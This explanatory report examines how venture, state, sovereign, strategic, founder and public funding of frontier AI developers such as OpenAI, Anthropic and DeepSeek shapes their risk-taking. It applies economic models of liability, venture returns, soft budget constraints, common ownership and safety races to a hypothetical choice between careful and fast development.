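# How State and Venture Financing Shape the Risk Appetite of Frontier AI Developers

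## Who pays for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They need huge numbers of specialized chips, the electricity to run them and sought-after researchers, and they must pay for most of this before they earn revenue from it. Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, earned 724 million yuan in revenue in 2025 and made an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan, more than four times as much, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). The money to cover such losses may come from venture capital funds, Chinese government funds, Gulf states' investment arms, large technology companies, the developer's own founder or, increasingly since 2026, members of the public who buy shares.

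These funders differ in how long they can wait and in what they hope to get back. They may also push developers toward different levels of risk, but this is hard to test because there are only about a dozen frontier developers in the world and most take money from several kinds of funder at once.

### How a venture fund works

A venture capital fund is a pool of money with a limited life that buys stakes in young companies and must sell them to repay its backers. These backers, called limited partners, are pension funds, university endowments, insurers, rich families and sometimes governments. They promise a sum at the start, pay it in over several years as the manager calls for it, and have no say over which companies the fund invests in. They are called "limited" because they can lose no more than they promised. The manager, called the general partner, is normally a venture firm. It picks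 the companies, negotiates the terms and often takes a seat on the board.

A typical venture fund lasts about ten years and can be extended by a year or two. The general partner makes most new investments in the first half of that period and spends the rest supporting the companies and looking for buyers. It collects a yearly management fee, commonly around 2% of the money investors have promised, and a share of the profit, commonly around 20%.

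If limited partners promise $1 billion, ten years of fees at 2% take $200 million (many funds lower the fee in later years). The remaining $800 million is enough for ten stakes of $80 million. One stake grows thirtyfold and sells for $2.4 billion. The other nine cost $720 million and bring in $600 million. The fund has collected $3 billion, and the first billion goes back to the limited partners. The general partner takes a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, or $400 million, and the limited partners take the rest. If the one big winner had returned nothing, the fund would have collected $600 million and the limited partners would have lost $400 million. The general partner would have earned no profit share but kept the fees.

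In venture investing, a few investments usually earn most of a fund's profit, a pattern investors call power-law returns. A general partner therefore looks for companies that could become enormous, and accepts that many will fail.

Venture money comes in stages. A company raises a round, spends it, and goes back for more at a new price. OpenAI is an example, though its rounds are far too large for an ordinary venture fund. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By March the round had grown to $122 billion and the valuation, including the new money, was $852 billion, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi’s MGX and BlackRock* (2026). The new money bought about 14% of the company, and the share of every earlier owner shrank accordingly. Staging lets investors stop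 paying if they dislike what they see, which gives a developer a strong reason to show progress before the next round.

The last step is the exit, when the fund sells its stake to another company or other investors, or on a stock exchange after the developer lists there. Until then, any gain is unrealized. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 at the earliest, citing its focus on AI safety. A fund that had bought OpenAI shares in 2019 would reach its tenth year in 2029, so such a delay matters more to it than to an owner with no closing date.

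### Other sources of money

A government guidance fund is a Chinese state-sponsored fund that invests public and private money in sectors the state has chosen. In *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang puts the capital committed to such funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, or 6.44 trillion yuan without infrastructure partnerships. These totals count commitments rather than cash paid in. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. National managers seldom choose companies themselves and usually pass the money down to regional and private funds, so the state often acts as a limited partner.

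A sovereign investor is a state-owned fund that invests national wealth, often abroad. It does not have to sell within ten years, and its owner may value a foothold in an industry as well as a return. The Qatar Investment Authority, for example, took part in a $65 billion Anthropic round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investment firm, is a less clear example because it manages other people's money, much as a general partner does. It closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above target, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). The money came from regional sovereign funds but also from pension funds and other large institutions outside Abu Dhabi, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026). However, MGX's chairman,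 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

A strategic investor is a company that invests partly to gain a customer, supplier or ally. Of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised by March 2026, Amazon contributed $50 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion, together about two-thirds. OpenAI announced these investments in February, along with $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group. On the same day, it announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing power. A strategic investor can profit from the developer's purchases even if its shares in the developer do poorly. Google DeepMind is the extreme case, since its parent company, Alphabet, owns it outright and funds it from its own business.

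A founder can fund a developer with personal wealth. Liang Wenfeng, who made a fortune from a hedge fund, ran the Chinese developer DeepSeek for years without outside investors. When DeepSeek first took outside investment in June 2026, Liang led the round, as Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Liang put in 20 billion yuan of a total of just over 50 billion, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. A founder who funds the company has no limited partners waiting to be repaid, and so is free to be patient or reckless.

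Public shareholders buy stock on an exchange and can sell it on any trading day. A company that raises money from them must publish regular accounts, and its share price is public. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX, which had by then absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, followed in June with an offering of $75 billion. On November 19 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion, a record on the initial count, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's total later rose to $85.7 billion, after its underwriters took up extra shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reported that the offer price of $83 a share implied a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares. On those figures, the offering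 was only about 5% of the company.

### Who funds whom in December 2026

Even OpenAI, the best-known frontier AI developer, cannot dictate its funding terms. In October it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which it presented as fixed. On November 6, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a smaller sum at a lower valuation. Six days later the total had reached $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI had therefore raised half the money it sought, at a valuation at least a tenth lower. These figures change quickly, and some reports from earlier in the year are already wrong.

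In May, Lazarus's *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (2026) named the state's main semiconductor fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek's first outside round. But when the round closed in June, Liang was the largest investor, followed by the internet company Tencent with 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL with 5 billion. A different state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, invested 1 billion yuan and held about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to company records cited in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) from 东方财富网 (East Money). By October, DeepSeek had reportedly lined up another $15 billion at a valuation of about $75 billion before the new money. The deal had not formally closed as of October 22, according to Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026).

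| Developer | Main funders | Recent round or listing | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Amazon, Google, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, venture funds, public shareholders | CBS News: $81.3bn Nasdaq listing, November 2026. Inquisitr: valuation about $1.5tn | A trust with no financial stake chooses most directors |
| OpenAI (US) | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft, MGX, venture funds | 24/7 Wall St.: $15bn by mid-November 2026, at $1.25tn | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
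| xAI, within SpaceX (US) | SpaceX and its public shareholders, MGX | Inquisitr: SpaceX listing, June 2026, $85.7bn in the end | Elon Musk |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | Alphabet | None; Alphabet funds it internally | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Mistral (France) | ASML, venture funds, the French public bank Bpifrance | €1.7bn round led by the chip-equipment maker ASML, September 2025 | Private shareholders, under an unpublished agreement |
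| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng, Tencent, CATL | Radar Digital: $15bn at about $75bn, not yet complete on October 22, 2026 | Liang Wenfeng |
| Zhipu (China) | City and provincial state funds, Alibaba, Tencent, public shareholders | Caixin: Hong Kong listing, January 2026; 15bn yuan Shanghai listing planned in June | Its founders, voting as a group |
| MiniMax (China) | Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds, public shareholders | Hong Kong listing, January 2026. Caixin: exploring a Shanghai listing | Its founders, through shares with extra votes |
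| Moonshot (China) | Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds | Lazarus: $700m at $10bn, January 2026; seeking $1bn at $18bn in May | Private shareholders, under an unpublished agreement |

In most of these companies, investors' voting power does not match the money they put in. Amazon and Nvidia supplied most of OpenAI's spring round but do not appoint its board, and buyers of SpaceX shares cannot outvote Musk. If funders shape what such developers do, they must do it largely through contract terms, the supply of chips, or the developer's need to raise more money.

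MGX is unusual in having backed three rival developers, and Varghese lists its stakes. MGX co-led a $30 billion Anthropic round at a valuation of $380 billion, joined the $65 billion round at $965 billion, and bought more shares in the November listing. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in that company. It also joined a $20 billion round at xAI and has a holding in SpaceX. At the close of Anthropic's first trading day, with the shares at $97.17, MGX put its unrealized gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in several competing firms. Such an owner gains less than an ordinary shareholder when one of its companies beats another. This might in principle slow a race, but nothing in MGX's record so far shows that it has tried to slow any of them down. It is helping to add capacity in France,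 where it plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing power with Mistral and Bpifrance. Mistral will have priority access.

In China, the state has the most influence as an investor in venture funds, which in turn invest in developers. According to Wang, state-owned capital supplied 82% of new limited-partner money in 2024. That figure covers venture funds in every sector, and it is high partly because other investors had pulled back. Venture fundraising that year was at its lowest in almost a decade, and foreign investors' share of deal value had fallen from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Government-linked investors have also become more active in AI. Lazarus, using PitchBook data, counts fewer than ten AI deals a year involving such investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Both governments have also restricted American investment in Chinese AI. The United States has done so since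 January 2025, and in April 2026 China's economic planning agency told Moonshot and others to get clearance before accepting American money.

The pool of AI funding is much smaller in China. All AI deals there have totaled about $10 billion or $11 billion a year since 2024, according to Lazarus, less than a tenth of OpenAI's spring round. Privately funded American developers are therefore also richer than state-funded Chinese ones, so a difference in safety spending between them might come from the size of their funding rather than its source.

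Foreign governments own parts of American AI developers through the Qatari fund and MGX. The US government had no publicly announced stake in one as of early December 2026, but it does hold shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Tom's Hardware puts its stake in Intel at 9.9%. OpenAI has suggested giving the government 5% of its shares, in a scheme that other AI companies would join. Those talks were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and neither side has since announced a deal. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund.

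### What "risk appetite" covers

A developer's risk appetite is the chance of failure or harm it accepts for a larger or earlier gain. It shows in several kinds of decision, and it can change in one without changing in the others.

Speed is the easiest to observe. It includes how soon one model follows another and how long a developer holds a finished model for testing before release. Technical and commercial bets are commitments that succeed only if something uncertain happens. A developer might spend a year's computing budget on an untried training method, or sign a ten-year lease on data centers before it has enough customers to fill them. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power a developer devotes to reducing harm from its models, along with the release delays it accepts for that purpose.

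A new funding round can increase several kinds of spending at once. MGX said that its investment in Anthropic would pay for more computing capacity for Claude and for "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Interpretability research studies how models arrive at their answers. The money may well go to both, but MGX's statement doesn't specify the split. It is hard to judge a developer's risk appetite from a rising safety budget without knowing how the rest of its spending changed.

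"Risk" can also refer either to what investors may lose or to what everyone else may lose. A fund that invests $100 million in a developer can lose no more than that, whether the product finds no customers or a model helps someone shut down a hospital network. In the hospital case, the larger loss is external harm, meaning damage to people who are neither owners nor customers of the developer. Lawsuits and regulation can make the company pay for part of that harm, but shareholders are not normally liable beyond their stake.

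A funder can accept a high financial risk while tolerating little risk of harm to the public, or the other way around. A patient founder might pay for a decade of research with no product in sight but hold back any model that failed a safety test. A nervous lender might insist on steady revenue from proven technology and see time spent on testing as lost sales. Evidence that venture investors back more speculative projects than state funds do, or the reverse, would therefore not show which of them puts the public in more danger.

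A government that owns shares in a developer answers for harm to its own citizens as well as for its investments, which might make it a more careful shareholder. But Axios noted that under OpenAI's proposal, a government with shares in the company would also have a financial interest in any decision about whether to limit the release of a model. A foreign sovereign fund shares in the developer's profits, while much of any harm may fall outside its own country.

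## What economic models predict about investors and risk

A company's funding terms can change the risks it takes, and economists have modeled several ways this may happen. Most of their models describe banks, factories or software startups rather than AI developers. This section applies each model to the same hypothetical choice to make them easier to compare.

A lab must choose between two projects. Under Careful, it tests its models at length and has a 90% chance of being worth $200 billion and a 10% chance of being worth nothing. Under Fast, it cuts testing short to get ahead and has a 25% chance of being worth $1,000 billion and a 75% chance of being worth nothing. Fast also brings a 5% chance of $2,000 billion in external harm.

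A project's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In billions of dollars, Careful is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 to its owners and Fast is worth 0.25 × 1,000 = 250. An investor with many other holdings can easily absorb the loss of any one of them, and so chooses Fast. But the expected harm from Fast is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, which leaves society with 150, so society does better with Careful.

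Because the numbers are invented, they can show that a change in incentives could reverse a choice, but not how often it does.

### Losses that fall on someone else

Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed that limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at their stake, can tempt an owner to gamble with lenders' money. Suppose a company owes its lenders a fixed sum X and turns out to be worth V. The shareholders receive V − X if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. This is the payoff of a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price. The option gains value when the possible outcomes are more spread out, because its holder benefits from the high ones and can decline to buy in the low ones.

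An owner who has already borrowed may therefore switch to a riskier project even if it is worth less in total. The owner's gain is

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂),

where S is the value of the shares, B the value of the lenders' claim, V the value of the whole company, and 1 and 2 stand for the safer and the riskier project. In words, the owner gains what the lenders lose, minus any fall in the company's total value.

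If Fast's chance of success in the example drops to 15%, it is worth 150 in total against Careful's 180, so an owner without debts chooses Careful. But if the lab owes lenders 150, Careful leaves the owner 50 nine times in ten, or 45 on average, while Fast leaves 850 with a 15% chance, or 127.5 on average. Choosing Fast therefore gains the owner 82.5. The lenders lose 112.5, because the average value of their claim drops from 135 to 22.5, and the company as a whole loses 30.

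Lenders can anticipate this. Jensen and Meckling point out that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur has put $10,000. Lenders who expect the switch will pay only 22.5 for the lab's promise, or will insist on contract terms that forbid the switch. The owner then bears the cost, and so has a reason to promise restraint and let lenders check. The people whom an AI accident would hurt have no such protection, because they sign no contract with the lab and set no price. They must rely on the law to make the lab pay afterwards.

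A lab can't pay more in damages than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled how this limit affects safety. Let x be the amount that a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm with assets of y, less than h, can lose only y. If it is liable for every accident it causes and cares only about its average costs, it minimizes x + p(x)y instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and the smaller its assets, the less it spends. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it should not build, and may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

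Suppose Fast again has a 25% chance of success, but the lab is now liable for all the harm it causes. If harm is equally likely whether or not the lab succeeds, victims have a 75% chance of suing a worthless company and a 25% chance of being able to collect 1,000. The lab's expected payment is 0.05 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 12.5, an eighth of the expected harm, and Fast is still worth 237.5 to its owners. Even if harm were still 5% likely overall but occurred only when the lab succeeded, the expected payment would be 50, leaving Fast worth 200, compared with 180 for the alternative. For the owners to prefer the alternative, the lab would have to be able to pay more than 1,400 whenever harm occurred.

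The same problem discourages safety spending. Suppose the lab could remove the 5% risk from Fast by spending 20. This would spare society 100 in expected harm, and the safer version of Fast, worth 230, would also be better than Careful. But if harm is equally likely whether Fast succeeds or fails, the lab would save only 12.5 in expected payments, so it would not spend the 20.

Shavell's result is weaker under a negligence rule. A firm that took proper care owes nothing, so even one that could not pay in full may find care worthwhile. But courts must know what proper care is, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) showed that some risk-averse injurers who could not pay for all the harm will spend more on care than some who could. A founder whose whole fortune is in one lab might be more careful than a rich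 corporation.

### Why a venture fund may want more risk than a founder

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) illustrates how strong power-law returns can be with figures from one large backer of venture funds: about 6% of investments produced about 60% of returns. The most successful funds had more losing investments than the others, but their best investment returned roughly seventy times its cost. Fast would therefore appeal to a fund that could back ten labs. Together the labs would be worth 2,500 on average, rather than 1,800, and if their fortunes were independent, all ten would fail only about 6% of the time.

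The fund manager's pay adds to this because a share of the profit with no share of the losses also works like an option. Suppose a fund had paid 150 for the lab and owned nothing else. The manager would earn 20% of a profit of 50 if Careful succeeded, or 9 on average, and 20% of a profit of 850 if Fast succeeded, or 42.5 on average. Fast is worth 39% more than Careful to the fund but almost five times as much to the manager, who would still prefer it if its chance of success were only 6%. Real funds hold many companies and calculate profit on all of them together, which reduces the effect. A manager who loses one fund's money on risky bets will also struggle to raise another fund.

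Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company and cannot spread the risk. Economists often represent the resulting caution with a square-root utility function, in which four times the money brings only twice the satisfaction. Careful scores 0.9 × √200 = 12.7 and Fast scores 0.25 × √1,000 = 7.9. This founder would value Careful the same as a guaranteed 162, and Fast the same as a guaranteed 62.5. The ranking is the same whether the founder owns all of the lab or a tenth of it.

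Broughman and Wansley think that venture investors want founders to take more risk than the founders would like. Under the standard theory, by contrast, investors monitor founders to stop them from wasting money or taking wild risks. In Broughman and Wansley's account, the two sides strike an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues a high-risk strategy, and in return the investors let the founder take some cash out early, keep the job through bad periods and avoid the worst consequences if the company fails.

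One example of the bargain between founders and investors is a startup that needs $20 million in two rounds. A low-risk strategy makes the company worth between $12 million and $75 million, with an average of $33 million. A high-risk strategy has a 50% chance of leaving it worthless and otherwise makes it worth $50 million or $150 million, with an overall average of $50 million. The founder is risk-averse, with square-root utility. The founder picks the low-risk strategy if the investors buy ordinary shares, but the high-risk one if they buy participating preferred stock, which repays their $20 million first and then also gives them a share of the rest.

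The same clause changes the founder's choice in the lab example from Careful to Fast. If investors must receive the first 150, the founder shares in the remaining 50 when Careful succeeds and in the remaining 850 when Fast does. Careful now scores 0.9 × √50 = 6.4 and Fast scores 0.25 × √850 = 7.3. The founder is as cautious as before, but a modest success now leaves much less to share. Any repayment above about 133 causes the switch.

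Preferred stock encourages the founder to take risks but doesn't make those risks easier to bear. Investors can make them easier to bear by buying some of the founder's own shares. In Broughman and Wansley's example, an investor pays the founder $2 million for shares if the company is doing well at the second round. The founder's average payout stays at $30 million, but the amount the founder would give up to avoid the uncertainty falls from $17.25 million to $14.79 million. The investor has seen the founder's strategy by then, so it can limit the offer to founders who took the risk.

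Investors seem to be monitoring less. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startup boards that venture investors controlled after the first large funding round fell from 37.3% to 10.1%. In some anecdotes, investors also press founders directly to grow faster. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, recalled that when he told a venture investor on its board that he planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014, the investor wanted five times as many. Zenefits knowingly let salespeople sell insurance without licenses until regulators in Washington state began to investigate.

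A simpler explanation for the decline in monitoring is that investors had too much money and too few founders to fund, so founders could demand control. Broughman and Wansley accept that this contributed. They chose the numbers in their example to give the founder a hard choice between an investor who monitors and one who does not, so the example cannot show how common their bargain is.

For frontier AI, the more doubtful assumption is that the founder is the cautious one. Someone who sets out to build the most powerful AI may like risk more than any pension fund does, or may care more about being first than about money. Investors would then not need to persuade the founder to take risks. Broughman and Wansley also measure risk by how widely a company's returns may vary, which is not the same as danger to the public.

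### Deadlines and the fear of running out of money

Some investors in Chinese startups demand a redemption clause, which obliges the company, and sometimes its founder, to buy back the investor's stake if the company misses a target. Suppose the lab's founder has signed such a clause and would lose everything if it took effect. Careful takes so long that it succeeds before the deadline only one time in five. Whenever Fast succeeds, it meets the deadline. Careful now scores 0.2 × √200 = 2.8 and Fast still scores 7.9, so the cautious founder chooses Fast. The founder would return to Careful only if its chance of succeeding before the deadline were above about 56%.

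Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, reaches the opposite prediction. In this model a startup has enough cash for now but believes that it will fail to raise its next round with probability p. It chooses how much risk, r, to take today, and the best choice is

r = [(1 − p²) × K]^(1/(1 − β)).

K combines the startup's value, the possible upside and the cost of taking risk. β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how fast extra risk widens the range of outcomes. The chosen risk, r, falls as p rises because a bold project has less appeal if the company may not survive to profit from it. With β at 0.5, raising p from zero to 50% cuts r by 44%.

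The two predictions differ because of what the founder believes about the target. Chen's founder takes p as given, and so doesn't expect a bolder strategy to improve the odds of getting the next round. In the deadline example, Fast gives the best chance of survival. Chen acknowledges that theory is ambiguous here, since a startup might also take more risk to impress future investors. Fear of losing funding should make a lab cautious if steady progress will satisfy its backers, and reckless if only a spectacular result will. A frontier developer that must beat its rivals' models to justify its next valuation looks closer to the reckless case.

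### Rescues, careers and public money

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that firms in socialist economies could ignore losses because they knew the state would cover them. He called this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations were political, such as that governments wanted to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) offered an economic explanation, in which even a funder who cares only about profit can fail to stop a bad project.

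Suppose a good project costs 100 and is finished after one stage. A poor project needs a second stage, which costs another 100, and is then worth 130. It should never start, because it costs 200 and is worth only 130. But the funder cannot tell the two apart in advance, and once it has spent the first 100, spending another 100 to get 130 makes sense. The manager of the poor project, who benefits from completing it whatever it earns, foresees this and applies for the money.

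Now divide the money between two funders with 100 each. To finish a poor project, the first must bring in the second and give up part of the return. It therefore has less reason to keep a close watch on the project, and with less supervision the finished project is worth only, say, 90. Nobody will pay another 100 for that. The manager of a poor project foresees this too and does not apply. In general, the number of funders matters when

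R₁ > 1 > R₂,

where R₁ is the expected return on each dollar spent to finish a poor project under a single funder, and R₂ is the return when the money must come from several.

A single large funder also has an advantage, because it has enough money to wait for slow projects to pay off. Dewatripont and Maskin show that scattered funders may also refuse to continue projects that are slow but very profitable, so capable entrepreneurs settle for quick, modest ones.

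All of this applies whether or not the funder is a government. Alphabet, as the sole owner of Google DeepMind, is closer to a single large funder than China's guidance funds are, because many different managers invest those funds' money.

A rescue can also change which project a lab chooses. Suppose the founder expects to keep 100 if the lab fails. This adds little to the score for Careful, which fails one time in ten, and much more to the score for Fast, which fails three times in four. Careful now scores 13.7 and Fast scores 15.4, so the cautious founder chooses Fast. Any expected rescue above about 55 would have the same effect. A funder with large reserves can therefore relieve the pressure to hurry while also making failure less frightening.

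Officials who invest public money neither keep the profits nor pay for the losses, so they care about how a result affects their careers. If their superiors punish failed investments, they will prefer Careful, which fails 10% of the time, to Fast, which fails 75% of the time. If their superiors promote them only for backing a local champion worth 500 or more, they will prefer Fast, which produces one 25% of the time, because Careful never does. If both matter, let W be the career benefit to an official from a champion and L the career harm from a failure. The official chooses Fast when 0.25W − 0.75L is greater than −0.1L, which is when W is more than 2.6 times L.

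The official considers external harm only if someone will blame them for it. If ordinary failures carry no penalty, an official who wants a champion still chooses Fast unless the blame for a disaster would hurt them more than five times as much as a champion would help them. They may well expect less blame than that if the harm would fall mostly on another province or country, or would come to light only after they had been promoted.

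### Patience with early failure

Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) deals with a choice between a familiar method and a new one. The new method is less likely to work at first, but trying it shows whether it is any good. Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to be a good method that works 80% of the time or a bad one that works 10% of the time. The new method then has a 45% chance of working on the first attempt. If it works, it is probably the good kind, and its chance of working again rises to 72%. If it fails, the researcher can go back to the familiar method. Over two attempts, a researcher who tries the new method first can expect 1.05 successes, compared with 1.00 for one who uses only the familiar method.

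A researcher who loses funding after one failure will never see that benefit, so they will stay with the familiar method. Manso finds that a contract meant to encourage exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for later success. This differs from a soft budget constraint because the funder agrees in advance to continue after an early failure, considering it worth learning from. Economists have tested this idea on investors and the firms they back.

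A patient funder could lead an AI developer to take more risks in its research but fewer with the public. Patience should encourage technical bets, such as an untried way of training models, and safety research that may produce nothing for years. It may also reduce the pressure to release a model before testing is complete.

### Owners and rivals

Suppose the lab now has a rival that would lose 400 if Fast succeeded. An investor with equal shares in both companies subtracts the rival's expected loss, 0.25 × 400 = 100, and values Fast at 150, so the investor prefers Careful, which is worth 180. The central idea of common-ownership theory is that such an investor considers how each company's choices affect the other, and so may want them to compete less fiercely.

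The investor's stakes in the lab and the rival need not be equal. If λ is the investor's share of the rival divided by its share of the lab, Fast is worth 250 − 100λ and is the better choice when λ is below 0.7. A fund with 2% of the lab and 1% of the rival has a λ of 0.5, so it would still prefer Fast.

Economists disagree about whether any of this happens in practice. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership had raised American airline fares by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reexamined the evidence and concluded that the link came from the airlines' market shares, not from who owned them.

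Critics also ask how a minority shareholder would influence a company. A fund that owns a few percent of a company cannot order it to compete less, and the company's other shareholders, who own nothing in its rival, would object. Managers often hold shares only in their own company. Defenders of the theory reply that common owners can reduce competition passively, for instance by not rewarding managers for beating rivals. This argument is harder to apply to frontier developers such as SpaceX and DeepSeek, where one person controls the votes, than to an airline that large funds dominate.

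Even a powerful common owner might push a lab toward the riskier choice, because it weighs losses to its own companies but not to the public. If Fast cost the rival 200 instead of 400, it would be worth 200 to the common owner, who would choose it even though the danger to outsiders was the same. An owner who also had an equal share in a chip supplier that earned an extra 50 whenever the lab chose Fast would value Fast at 200, and choose it, even with the rival's loss at 400. Nvidia, for example, has reason to favor a race in which developers all buy more chips.

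A race can make developers cut safety even when a disaster would ruin them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

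Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so that

s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en),

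as long as μ is less than en. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five. More surprisingly, knowledge is dangerous. If each of two teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risk to catch up.

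Armstrong and colleagues do not include investors in their model, but funders can influence most of these quantities. Funding another developer raises n, the number of teams. An owner with equal stakes in every team has no enmity and would choose full safety if it could dictate the teams' choices. Developers also learn more about where they stand from the demonstrations and accounts that investors require. However, in this model the first success ends the race and safety is only a handicap. Actual developers keep releasing competing AI systems, and some of their customers will pay for a safer one.

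### What customers will pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models demand for safer products. One developer sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the AI gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training, though the agencies' own data suits their needs better.

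Each agency tops up the developer's effort until total safety training reaches

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here b measures how costly a lack of safety training is, β how quickly training reduces errors, λ the price of training data, and A how much an agency's profit depends on its costs. Competition increases A because an agency with fewer accidents can win business from the others. With two agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is a third higher than if they tried to maximize their joint profit. If β is 1, this increase leads them to aim for about 15% more safety training.

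The developer has the opposite problem. Its safety training benefits every agency, but it must bargain over its fees and cannot collect the whole benefit. If it charges subscriptions and has half the bargaining power, and the agencies also train for safety themselves, it does roughly a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry as a whole. This assumes that the developer's data suits the agencies moderately well (again 0.5 out of 1).

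An owner of the entire industry would want the developer to do more safety training but the agencies to do less, because some of the agencies' extra effort goes into taking customers from one another. This complicates the case for common ownership.

The model includes no investors, but a profit-seeking investor should welcome any safety spending that customers will pay for. Tsoy analyzes only errors such as toxic language and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. In the lab example, no customer pays to remove the 5% danger.

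### Why the terms matter more than the label

Set side by side, the results of the example do not divide neatly into state and private money.

| Who decides, and on what terms | Careful | Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with many holdings (expected value) | 180 | 250 | Fast |
| Investor with an equal share in a rival (expected value) | 180 | 150 | Careful |
| Official whose superiors punish failure (chance of failure) | 10% | 75% | Careful |
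| Official who needs a champion (chance of one) | 0% | 25% | Fast |
| Founder with ordinary shares (utility) | 12.7 | 7.9 | Careful |
| Founder, if investors get the first 150 (utility) | 6.4 | 7.3 | Fast |
| Founder with a buy-back deadline (utility) | 2.8 | 7.9 | Fast |
| Founder who expects a rescue of 100 (utility) | 13.7 | 15.4 | Fast |

A state fund could employ either official and could write a buy-back deadline into its contracts. A private investor could be patient or hold shares in a rival. To predict how much risk a lab will take, it is more useful to know what happens to the people in charge after a failure, a delay or a modest success than whether the funding is public.

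These predictions rest on assumptions that fit AI developers poorly. The weakest is that everyone knows the odds. If Fast's other numbers stay the same, it is better for society than Careful only if the chance of harm is below 3.5%. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new frontier model that precisely. Two people with identical incentives could therefore make opposite choices, and an investor who believes the chance is 1% will sincerely think Fast is better for society.

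Investors in frontier AI also probably cannot spread their risk, because there are so few developers to choose from and a general loss of confidence in AI would hurt most of these developers at once. OpenAI's failure may hurt an investor as heavily committed to it as SoftBank almost as much as it would hurt a founder.

In most of the models, whoever has the incentive also makes the decision, but the largest investors in frontier developers often lack the votes to impose their choice. An investor who prefers Fast must therefore give the people who run the lab a reason to prefer it too.

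## What American developers' contracts and filings give investors

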